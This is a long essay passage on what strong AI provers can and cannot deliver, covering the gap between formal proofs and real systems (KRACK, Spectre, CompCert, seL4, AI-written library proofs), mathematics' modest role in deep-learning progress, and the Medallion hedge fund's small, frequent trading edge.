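AI systems have already helped with one calculation of this type in particle physics. Yang–Mills theory provides the equations for gluons, but the standard method of calculating quantities called amplitudes adds up 220 diagrams for six gluons and more than ten million for ten. By February 2026, five researchers had worked out a special set of amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 simplified their expressions and suggested a formula for any number of gluons. A version of the model then reasoned for about 12 hours and produced a proof, which the researchers checked against two standard requirements, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula*.

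Physicists had usually assumed that these amplitudes were zero. Anthropic (2026) judged that the main result was the humans' discovery that they can be nonzero. The amplitudes are nonzero only for special arrangements of particles with complex momenta or in a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider can measure them directly. The formula has not yet proved useful in a calculation about real collisions.

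The United States has relied on simulations instead of explosive nuclear tests since 1992. Its scientists can check these simulations against records of more than 1,000 earlier tests, which a country with equally good mathematics but no history of testing could not do.

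## Why a proof about a model may not hold for the real system

A formal proof about a program, a network or a machine applies to a mathematical description of it. Model fidelity is how closely that description matches the real system, and no proof checker can measure it. Simulations have the same weakness. American weapons scientists compare theirs with old test records because a correct calculation can start from a wrong description of a warhead.

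Software should be the easiest case, because people write every line of a program and can describe it exactly. Even so, a proof has to connect five things: the specification (a precise statement of what the program should do), the source code, the compiler that translates the code into machine instructions, the processor that runs them, and the environment of networks, disks and people. Researchers have found failures at each of these points.

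### Specifications that leave out the flaw

Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Somebody has to think to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and even then the program could take a century to finish unless somebody also thinks to limit its running time.

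Wi-Fi security failed in this way. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and gives both sides the same key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on it called KRACK. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message. If the access point gets no reply, it sends that message again, and the phone reinstalls the same key, which resets a counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different. An attacker can force the reset by blocking the phone's reply.

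In the one-time pad described earlier, the key digit 9 turned the message digit 4 into 3. If the sender reuses the 9 to encrypt the message digit 6, the sum is 15 and the sender transmits 5. An attacker who guesses that the first message digit was 4 can work out the key digit from the 3, and then the second message digit from the 5. Such guesses are often easy because many packets contain standard text.

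KRACK doesn't contradict the 2005 theorem, since the key stays secret and both sides agree on it. But the model didn't include when a device installs the key, so the proof didn't cover installing it twice. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues proved that the corrected protocol resists such attacks, using a model that includes installation and the counters. A year later Vanhoef published more design flaws, this time in how Wi-Fi splits and combines packets.

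The cryptocurrency Zcash had an even simpler omission. Its users prove that a payment is valid without revealing the details. In June 2026 Zcash disclosed that one condition was missing from the check against spending the same money twice, so a fraudulent payment could pass. Anyone who noticed could have created unlimited counterfeit coins. According to Axiom, a company that works on formal verification, the flaw went unnoticed through four years of testing and audits before a security researcher found it with an Anthropic model.

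### From source code to machine instructions

Many proofs concern a simplified model of a program. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about the rules that ensure a blockchain's users can pay their fees. The team started from a written design before any code existed and found a bug within a few weeks. Later it had to prove separately that the actual C++ function does the same thing as the model.

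FlashProve, which Anthropic and its collaborators released in the autumn of 2026, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system has three versions, one in a paper, one in Lean and one in the running code, and that the team doesn't promise they all match. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean file did have a mismatch of this kind.

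Even the real source code doesn't fully determine what a program does. The C language leaves some operations undefined, and a compiler may assume that they never happen. Runtime Verification, a formal methods company, ran into this while comparing C code from an operating system's kernel with a rewrite in Rust. The C code calculates the memory needed for an image by multiplying bits per pixel, width and height in 32-bit arithmetic, then dividing by 8. For an image of 16,384 × 8,192 pixels at 32 bits each, the product is 2³², which wraps around to 0. The program would then reserve no memory for an image that needs 512 megabytes. The kernel's developers use a compiler setting that makes the wraparound predictable, but the company had left it out, and the same C code behaved differently. Runtime Verification found no way to exploit this in the kernel itself.

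Compilers also have bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs that avoid undefined operations, translated each one with several compilers, and compared the results of running the translated programs. When one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

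One of those compilers was CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts among the first major successes of large-scale verification. Its developers had proved most of it correct. Some of its mistranslations came from the part that reads the C text, which had no proof, and others came from the formal description of the processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432 because the description left out that the instruction only has room for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The proofs did cover the middle part of the compiler, and there Yang and colleagues found none of the bugs they had found in every other compiler. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert's development version and found no mistranslations.

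### Processors and the Spectre attacks

A proof about machine instructions assumes that the processor carries them out as documented. In 2024 researchers at CISPA, a German research centre, found a design fault in the XuanTie C910 processor that violates this assumption. The C910 uses RISC-V, an open standard that defines a set of instructions and their effects. Because of the fault, some of the processor's instructions let any program write directly to the computer's physical memory and take over the machine.

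Engineers can reduce this risk by proving properties of the processor as well. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) reports a proof that a small RISC-V processor design performs the same memory operations as its formal specification for any stream of instructions. But if the specification is insecure, every chip that follows it will have the flaw. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes proofs about the security of an instruction set, along with tests generated from the formal description used in the proofs.

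The Spectre attacks, disclosed in January 2018, work even on a processor that follows its specification. Suppose an attacker asks a program for item 5,000 of a 100-item list, and the program checks that an item exists before reading it. To save time, the processor guesses the outcome of the check and carries on before the check finishes. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results. By then it may have read a secret byte from beyond the end of the list and used that byte to choose which of 256 memory locations to read next. The contents of the chosen location stay in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 locations, and the fastest read reveals the byte. Paul Kocher and colleagues read about 10,000 bytes a second this way with unoptimised code.

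A program can leak secrets like this even if its developers have proved that it never reads past the end of a list. Such a proof covers the official results of the instructions, and the usual description of a processor leaves out the cache and how long instructions take.

### Networks, disks and people

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified distributed systems. Such systems use several computers that work together, for example to keep copies of the same data. The researchers found 16 bugs, of which eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the operating system and network, three in specifications, and two in the verification tools. One proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, which real networks sometimes do. One of the tools could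 count a proof as successful when the prover had crashed.

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols themselves, which the developers had set out to prove correct. Comparable unverified systems did have protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked for the part they covered. The study included only three research systems, so it can't show how common bugs are in verified software generally.

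A 2026 test had a similar outcome. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million test runs of a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been verified in Lean. The runs exposed no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did expose two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover, including a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run.

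A correct argument can also fail when people move a program to a new environment. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996, about 40 seconds into flight, after software from Ariane 4 tried to store a number in too few bits. Engineers had correctly concluded that the number would stay small enough on Ariane 4, but the new rocket built up horizontal speed much faster. In April 2026, thieves took $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO, although every audited component on the blockchain behaved as specified. Runtime Verification traces the loss to the systems around the blockchain.

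### How far verification carries

seL4 is the best evidence that verification works outside the laboratory. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that about 8,700 lines of C code match the specification. The proof ran to around 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years. It assumes that the hardware and a small amount of other code work correctly, and it doesn't exclude timing attacks such as Spectre.

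In 2015 the US military tested seL4 on Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. It gave a team of professional hackers six weeks and access to part of the helicopter's computer system, but they couldn't break into the rest from there.

AI has made proofs of this kind far less work to write. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned each test into a statement that no permitted input causes a crash, then proved it for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. An input can be almost 64 MB long, so the number of possible inputs has more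 than 150 million digits, and testing could never cover them all.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point. Nobody is going to read them, but the proof checker Rocq accepted them. Anthropic's guarantee depends on the conditions in the table, which come from EconoTimes and РБК-Україна.

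| What the proofs cover | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| 239 specified entry points | A program may use the libraries in other ways |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | The library may finish normally with a wrong answer |
| Inputs under 64 MB | A larger input may cause a crash |
| Code compiled for RISC-V | Most phones and computers use other processors, so they run different machine code |
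| One sequence of instructions at a time | Tasks that run simultaneously may interfere with each other |
| Statically linked programs, with all their code in one file | Code that the program loads while it runs may behave differently |
| A model of Linux and of the processor | Real Linux or a real chip may differ from the model |

Like any such proofs, these also depend on Rocq and on the specifications. But they give much stronger results than more testing could have. While working on them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude repaired the bugs and proved the repaired versions, so the guarantee doesn't cover old copies.

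Some verified code is already in commercial use. A Lean (2026) presentation describes SampCert, which generates the random noise that Amazon's cloud service adds to statistics to protect people's privacy. The proof, more than 12,000 lines long, uses Fourier analysis and the Poisson summation formula from Mathlib, so a library of pure mathematics helped to build a product. But the proof doesn't cover the tool that converts the Lean program into the code that Amazon runs.

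A customer therefore learns little from the word "verified" without a list of assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation's list for one system includes the official RISC-V specification and the tools that translate it into Lean. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but isn't filled with confidence when someone announces a verified system. People also dispute what has been achieved. In February 2026, Symbolic Software reported in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* that its researchers had found five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for high-assurance cryptography. By the same account, Cryspen accused them of acting in bad faith.

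### Systems that nobody can describe exactly

Engineers can at least read a program's code, but they have no such text for a bridge full of people or a country in an epidemic, and a stronger prover doesn't give them one. The probability that a proved conclusion fails in reality is at most the probability that the proof is wrong plus the probabilities that each assumption is wrong. If these are 1% for the proof and 2% for each of five assumptions, the conclusion has at most an 11% chance of failing. A perfect prover would only reduce that limit to 10%.

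London's Millennium Bridge shows how an assumption can fail. It opened in June 2000 and swayed sideways so much that its owners closed it two days later. The designers had treated walkers as a load that doesn't react to the bridge, but people on a swaying surface adjust their steps, which pushes the surface further in the direction it is already moving. In a later experiment, the bridge moved little with 156 people on it, but the sway grew rapidly after ten more joined. Further theorems about the original equations would not have revealed this effect, and engineers had to measure the force with real walkers.

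People's behaviour can also change because of the model. In the simplest model of an epidemic, people mix at random and each infected person infects R others at the start. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

If R is 2.5, z is about 89%. But if people hear that forecast and stay at home, R might fall to 1.2, and z to about 31%. The equation is correct for both values of R, but a government needs to know how people will react to its announcement, and the equation doesn't include that. Economists and traders have the same problem with models of markets. In public policy, people often disagree about the goal too, so there is no agreed specification.

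### Using a prover to decide what to measure

A strong prover could still help find a more accurate model. It could work out the consequences of thousands of rival models, find where they disagree most, and recommend a measurement there. Suppose the air resistance on a vehicle moving at v metres per second is 2v newtons in one model and 0.2v² newtons in another. Both give 20 newtons at 10 metres per second, so more tests at that speed would not help choose between them. At 20 metres per second, the first gives 40 newtons and the second 80, so even a crude test would distinguish them.

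An AI system could also remove a proof's assumptions one at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds. Engineers would then know which assumptions matter and could test those first. Fonseca and colleagues did something like this by hand. They also built a toolkit that tests the boundary between verified and unverified code and can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

I find this reply convincing within limits. The approach would save a lot of time in engineering, where tests are expensive and people often choose them by habit. It works less well when every candidate model omits the same thing. If none of them includes the bridge's effect on the walkers, they can all agree and still be wrong. A machine that has read widely is less likely to make that mistake, since Japanese engineers had described the effect on a crowded footbridge in 1993. But the measurements themselves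 still take time, and some quantities, such as a population's reaction to a new kind of crisis, can't be measured in advance.

### Attackers and defenders

An attacker needs only one flaw, so a defender has to fix them all. Ordinary testing can't show that no flaws remain, but a proof can do so for one class of flaws, if its assumptions hold. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes such proofs much easier to produce, security may stop depending on a race to repair the next vulnerability. Galois has a commercial interest in verification, but the argument is sound for code that somebody maintains.

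The same tools also help attackers, because a failed attempt to prove a program safe often points to an input that breaks it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model formalise one of the company's software packages and, from a couple of short prompts, got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. An attacker could use the same method to find bugs in anyone's public code. Keeping the source secret may not be much protection either, since the library proofs were about compiled code.

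Attackers also need less of a specification than defenders do. A defender who wants a program to be correct has to write down what it should do, and Tolmach and Klaus think that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. An attacker can often start from something much simpler, such as a way to write outside the program's own memory, without knowing what the program is for.

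Defenders then have to get their repairs to users. Anthropic and its partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in 2026, Help Net Security reports. According to Susan Hill, only 75 of 530 flaws reported to maintainers had been fixed by the time of Anthropic's update. Replacing software with a verified version is slower still. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that old languages such as COBOL may lack the precise mathematical definition that a proof needs, and that people might not adopt verified code even when it exists.

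Over the next few years, I expect easier verification to help attackers against organisations that update slowly, and to help defenders who can replace their software quickly. A laboratory with an unusually strong prover could do both, securing its own computers and finding many flaws in other organisations' systems.

How much defenders gain also depends on how they arrange their systems. If an attacker can enter through any of 100 components, verifying 90 of them leaves ten ways in. It can be better to verify the small part that isolates the components from one another, as the engineers did on the Little Bird helicopter. They didn't need to prove every program on it secure, because seL4 stopped an attacker who controlled one program from reaching the others.

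## How much mathematical theory has contributed to deep learning

AI research is the one route from mathematics to power that could also improve the AI's mathematics. If a prover's theorems made the next model better or cheaper to train, that model could prove more theorems, which would help with the model after it. The strength of this loop depends on how much AI progress comes from theorems.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, or 1.5 times a year. Suppose theorems account for a tenth of that progress, and a superhuman prover supplies them ten times faster. The rate would rise to 2.85 halvings a year, and the computing needed would fall each year by a factor of about 7 instead of 2.8. If theorems account for only a hundredth, the factor would be about 3.1.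 Both shares are invented. Training on mathematics might also make a model better at programming and other work, as Yudkowsky expects, but that improvement wouldn't depend on the theorems.

### Practice before theory

Deep learning trains neural networks, which contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training program measures the network's error, or loss, on a batch of examples. It then calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

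Theorists have long wanted to know why a network that fits its training examples also does well on new ones. The classical answer was that if a model fits its training data but is too limited to fit arbitrary data, it must have found a real pattern. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. With the correct labels, a network of about 1.6 million parameters got roughly 86% of new images right. With random labels, the same network still learned every training example, but got about 10% of new images right, which is chance.

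Rademacher complexity is a classical measure of, roughly, how well a type of model can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum of 1, so the resulting bound on the error rate for new images doesn't rule out any error rate. The bound is also the same for the network that learned and the one that memorised, since the two have the same design. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a paper from August 2026, still treats the result as a puzzle. In the ten years between the two papers, engineers built far larger networks without waiting for an explanation.

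Most deep learning models already used batch normalisation by the time its original explanation came into doubt. The technique rescales the values inside a network so that, across each batch of training examples, they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs stable while the earlier layers changed. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by adding random noise after the normalisation, with an average and variance that changed at every step. This made the inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalisation, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation. They proposed instead that the technique makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so that larger steps are safe.

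The inventors of Adam, the most popular training algorithm, published an incorrect proof that it converges, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a measure of their recent size. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that the proof assumed Adam's effective step size never grows. It can grow because Adam gives old gradients less and less weight.

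They also gave a simple counterexample. Suppose x must lie between −1 and 1, and the slope of the loss is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. Every three steps the slopes add up to 1, so the best choice is x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent gets there because one step of 3 outweighs two of 1. Adam shrinks the large step most. With the settings in the paper, it takes one step of about 1.05 units in the right direction and two of about 0.76 and 0.97 in the wrong direction, so it ends up at x = 1, the worst possible point.

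Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, a corrected version of Adam that keeps track of the largest gradients. It has better guarantees, but Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, observe that Adam still seems to be more popular. They extend the counterexample to every setting of Adam's two main parameters. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained successfully with settings that the 2018 counterexamples already covered.

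*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how Adam can work in practice despite counterexamples in which it fails to converge. Theorists built the counterexamples by fixing Adam's settings and then choosing a problem on which those settings fail, whereas engineers start with a problem and adjust the settings. For a fixed class of problems, Adam does converge, at least to the neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero, if it forgets old gradients slowly enough. The proof also implies that Adam should forget more slowly when batches are small, and experiments on language models support this. But the first version of the paper came out in 2022, eight years after Adam.

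Scaling laws, which companies use to plan their largest training runs, came from fitting curves to experimental results. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's loss falls roughly as computing to the power −0.05, so ten times as much computing reduces it by about 11%. Two years later DeepMind fitted new curves and concluded that companies were building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Its model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion that was trained with about the same amount of computing. No theorem predicted either result. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody can yet reliably calculate such exponents in advance.

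### The "alchemy" dispute

Ali Rahimi of Google complained about this in December 2017, when he and Benjamin Recht accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said, according to Synced (2017). Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that in the history of technology, the working device has almost always come before the theory. Rahimi and Recht replied in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by "alchemy" they had meant a method that produces practical results.

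LeCun was right that practice came before theory. Steam engines, for example, came before thermodynamics. But thermodynamics then helped engineers build better engines, so theory can be useful even when it comes later. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares deep learning to cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman. Public-key encryption shows how much the right mathematical ideas can change a field.

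### Where mathematics helped

Several important methods came from people thinking mathematically. In some cases the designers worked out what to build from a theorem. In others they guessed a good design from mathematical ideas and tested it by experiment. Only the first approach would be certain to benefit from a superhuman prover.

Maximal update parametrisation, or µP, is the best example of a theorem that changed practice. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from all the units below. Training changes the weights on those signals in a coordinated way, so the changes accumulate. If a layer is 32 times as wide, the same learning rate can change its output 32 times as much. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out what happens under different scaling rules as the width goes to infinity. Under some rules, training diverges or has no effect. Under the rest, the network either keeps its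 internal features almost frozen or continues to learn new ones, and µP is the rule that lets every layer learn as much as possible. With the Adam optimiser, µP divides the learning rate by 32 for a layer that is 32 times as wide.

A theorem about infinitely wide networks helps engineers tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. In 2022 Yang and colleagues used a model with 40 million parameters to choose settings for one with 6.7 billion. Experiments had to establish that the transfer works well at ordinary widths, and Simon and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't fully explain why it does.

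Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, owes more to mathematical fluency. It treats the update to a layer as a matrix, which stretches some directions more than others, and makes the stretching factors roughly equal using Newton–Schulz iteration, a method from numerical analysis. The simplest version replaces each factor s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, which takes 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon in 2024, chose different coefficients that get close to 1 in fewer steps but don't converge to it. He accepted the imprecision because it did no harm in his experiments.

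In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed only about half as much computing as AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Researchers at Stanford then tuned AdamW more carefully and found that the best methods of Muon's type were 1.4 times faster than AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports that developers still used Muon for leading open models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-5, and that in its tests on Kimi K2, Muon's extra arithmetic reduced useful training speed by about 2%. Heilman and Mohanty's counterexample also applies to Muon, and Simon and colleagues list the reason for Muon's success as an open question.

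Diffusion models, which generate images, came from statistical physics. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed adding noise to data little by little until only noise remained, then training a network to reverse the process. An older mathematical result made this feasible. If each step adds only a little Gaussian noise, the reverse step is also approximately Gaussian, so the network has to learn little more than the average of that reverse step. The method didn't produce excellent images until 2020, after Jonathan Ho and colleagues dropped the weights that the theory assigned to different noise levels, because the images looked better without them.

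State-space models process a text while keeping a fixed-size summary of what came before. In 2020 Albert Gu and colleagues derived a rule for updating the summary so that it is the best polynomial approximation of the past input, under a precise definition of "best". In a test on handwritten digits, given one pixel at a time, a model with this rule reached 98% accuracy, compared with 60% for a random rule. In this case a theorem supplied the design, but Mamba, the best-known successor, uses a much simpler rule that depends on the input, because that worked better on language.

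FlashAttention, by Tri Dao and colleagues, speeds up attention, the step in which a language model compares each word with the others. Each comparison gives a score, and the model turns a word's scores into shares by dividing the exponential of each score by the total of the exponentials. Chips used to spend much of their time moving the full table of scores in and out of slow memory. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks and corrects the total after each one. It subtracts the highest score so far before taking exponentials, so scores of 1 and 2 give a total of e⁻¹ + 1, or 1.37. When a score of 4 arrives, the program multiplies this total by e⁻² and adds 1, which gives 1.19, the same as if it had processed all three scores at once. The algebra is easy, and the important insight was that memory traffic, not arithmetic, was slowing the chip down.

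The gains in the table are the developers' own figures.

| Method | Reported gain | Role of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| µP | Tuning cost 7% of one full training run | Theorem, then experiments |
| Muon | About half the computing of AdamW | Mostly fluency |
| Diffusion models | Much better images; a 2020 shortcut made generation 10 to 50 times faster | Known theorem and fluency |
| State-space models | Cost grows with text length, not its square; Mamba generates text up to 5 times faster | Theorem at first, later mostly fluency |
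| FlashAttention | Training 15% faster for BERT and up to 3 times faster for GPT-2 | Simple algebra and knowledge of chips |

### Attempts at a theory

Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, still write that it "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They expect a "learning mechanics" that, like physics, predicts averages and is tested by experiment.

The learning rate is one example. If the loss is ½sx², where s is its curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηs. For η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so x approaches the minimum. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so x swings further from the minimum with each step. The threshold for the curvature is 2/η, and classical advice was to stay below it. In 2021, experiments showed that the curvature in real networks often rises to this threshold and hovers there while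 the loss continues to fall. Theorists have since explained why training doesn't diverge and can predict its path in some detail, at least when each step uses all the data. They still can't explain well why the curvature rises.

Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to work out the theory on its own, and that people need a theory they can read to oversee AI systems. The second reply looks weaker after the autumn of 2026. Still, explaining the scaling exponents is a much vaguer task than proving the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean can't check whether a theory matches a real network.

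### Machine-made theorems about training

AI systems have begun to prove large numbers of theorems about training algorithms. *LongTails* (Tyurin, Pham et al., 2026) describes a system in which a researcher fixes a type of problem and AI agents look for algorithms that provably need fewer steps. Lean checks the proofs. The system has produced more than 100 results that the researchers consider new. One reduces a term in the number of gradient calculations from L₁R to (L₁R)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, where R is the distance to the solution and L₁ measures how fast the curvature can grow. If L₁R is 1,000, the term falls to 100.

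That would be a large saving in a training run, but the result requires a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks generally don't have. It also bounds only the worst case, and typical runs may already be much faster. Another LongTails result, which covers losses of other shapes, shows that when gradients are occasionally extreme, the number of steps Adam needs grows as slowly with the required accuracy as any method can achieve. This is reassuring, but it doesn't make Adam any faster.

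Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, credits GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with solving a problem about minimizing a convex function using only its values, not its gradient. With d parameters, guaranteeing a certain accuracy this way takes at least about d² evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, or about 10¹⁸ for a billion parameters. The result helps explain why gradients are valuable, but engineers already use them.

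AI has also improved training without proving anything. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent watched a training run and rewrote the training algorithm's code as it went. The paper reports that this approach matched or beat the best standard recipe on image and language tasks that nobody had tuned a recipe for. AlphaEvolve likewise found its faster kernel for Gemini by timing versions of the code. No laboratory seems to have publicly credited a training improvement to a theorem that an AI system proved. This is weak evidence that such theorems don't help training, because laboratories keep most of their training methods secret and the strongest provers are only months old.

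### What sets the pace

On this record, deep learning has advanced mainly through experiments and computing, and proofs have contributed little directly. The Epoch AI researchers found that growth in computing had contributed even more to language models than better methods had, and researchers needed experiments to find or refine most of the better methods described above. New theorems therefore probably do little to speed up AI progress at present.

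Mathematical fluency could create a stronger feedback loop, but the loop would still need computing power. If a model proposes 1,000 new designs and testing each takes 1% of the computing for a full training run, the tests alone would use as much computing as ten full runs. Small tests can also mislead. Muon's advantage, for example, shrinks as models get larger. A prover's most valuable contribution here may be another result like µP, which lets engineers learn more about large models from small ones.

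I would change my mind if someone calculated a scaling exponent from the data and the network's design before training, and the calculation held for a large model. A more direct test would be to give two equally good teams the same computing budget and let only one use a superhuman prover. If the team with the prover repeatedly trained much better models, and could trace the difference to particular theorems, theory would matter far more than it has so far.

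## Mathematicians in finance

Finance has turned mathematical talent into money more directly than AI research has. Quantitative hedge funds, or quant funds, use computer models to decide what to buy and sell. A trader who finds a pattern in prices doesn't need to build a factory or run a clinical trial before using it. The most successful quant fund therefore gives a rough idea of how much mathematicians can gain without most of the usual delays. But it is the best of thousands of funds, so its results are a poor guide to what a typical group of mathematicians could expect.

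### The Medallion fund

James Simons broke codes for a US defence institute in the 1960s and then led the mathematics department at Stony Brook University in New York. In 1974 he and Shiing-Shen Chern published a geometry paper that later became important in theoretical physics. He left academia in 1978 to trade currencies, and his firm, Renaissance Technologies, launched the Medallion fund in 1988. His first recruits included Lenny Baum, another codebreaker, and the mathematician James Ax.

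Zuckerman (2023), in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, calculates that Renaissance's Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and made more than $100 billion in trading profits. After the fund's very high fees, investors received about 39% a year. In its later years, Renaissance made over $7 billion annually with about 300 employees, or more than $23 million per employee.

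In a 2020 paper, *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, the finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated from these figures that $100 invested in 1988, with all profits reinvested and no fees, would have become nearly $400 million by the end of 2018. In standard theory, high returns are a reward for accepting losses when the market falls. But Medallion had no losing year before fees in 31 years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, and Cornell found no satisfactory explanation. AIER, an American economics institute, cautions that outsiders can hardly verify the returns, because only regulators and auditors have had access to the firm's books.

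### A small edge, many times a day

Peter Brown, the firm's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2014 that Medallion's predictions were profitable "only slightly more often than not". The fund made up for this by making about 300,000 trades a day, according to the testimony in Sileret's *Renaissance Technologies*.

Suppose a trader wins or loses $1 on each bet and wins 51% of the time. The trader has about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 independent bets and about a 98% chance after 10,000. The average gain per bet is still two cents, so Medallion also borrowed heavily. A former employee put its positions at four to seven times its capital.

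One early pattern led the firm's model to buy late on Friday and sell early on Monday if a price had clearly been rising. Using such a pattern doesn't require advanced mathematics. Nick Patterson, a former codebreaker who worked at the firm, said its most important statistical tool was simple regression, which fits a straight line to two quantities. He thought the firm still needed brilliant people, because they were less likely to choose the wrong variables or overlook an obviously absurd result. Seven employees with doctorates did nothing but clean and organise data.

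Simons gave a similar account in an interview that Alpha Architect (2015) transcribed. He described the work as mostly statistics, with some "fairly sophisticated" applied mathematics to control the combined risk of all the positions. The geometry that made him famous as a mathematician doesn't appear in his account.

Good engineering was at least as important. In Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), Brown recalls that when he arrived in 1993, the firm's share-trading simulator made money but its real trading system consistently lost money. His colleagues had been checking that the two programs matched by reading the code. Brown and Robert Mercer, who had both worked on speech recognition at IBM, rewrote the whole system. Brown also says trading costs will "eat you alive" if a firm gets the details wrong.

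This helps explain why Renaissance's edge lasted more than 30 years, longer than any of the codebreaking secrets described earlier. The firm made employees sign 30-page secrecy agreements, but it also had no single theorem that a rival could rediscover. Brown estimated in 2014 that its system contained a million lines of code and represented a thousand person-years of work. A superhuman AI might repeat much of that work quickly, but it would still need the firm's data or a good substitute.

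### Why Medallion stayed small

A $10 billion fund that earned 66% a year and reinvested all its profits would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years ($10 billion × 1.66¹⁰). Medallion held about $10 billion in the 2010s but paid out its profits to its investors. At the same rate of return, a fund that stays at $10 billion makes $6.6 billion a year, or $66 billion in ten years.

It had to stay small because large trades move prices against the trader. As an illustration, suppose a model predicts that a share will rise by 10 cents per $100, and that buying $1 million of it adds 2 cents per $100 to the cost. In real markets, this extra cost per $100 grows roughly as the square root of the trade's size, so a trade four times as large adds 4 cents per $100. The profit is $800 on $1 million and $2,400 on $4 million. It peaks at about $3,700 for a trade of around $11 million, and at $25 million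 the extra cost cancels the gain. A better prediction raises the most profitable trade size but doesn't remove the limit.

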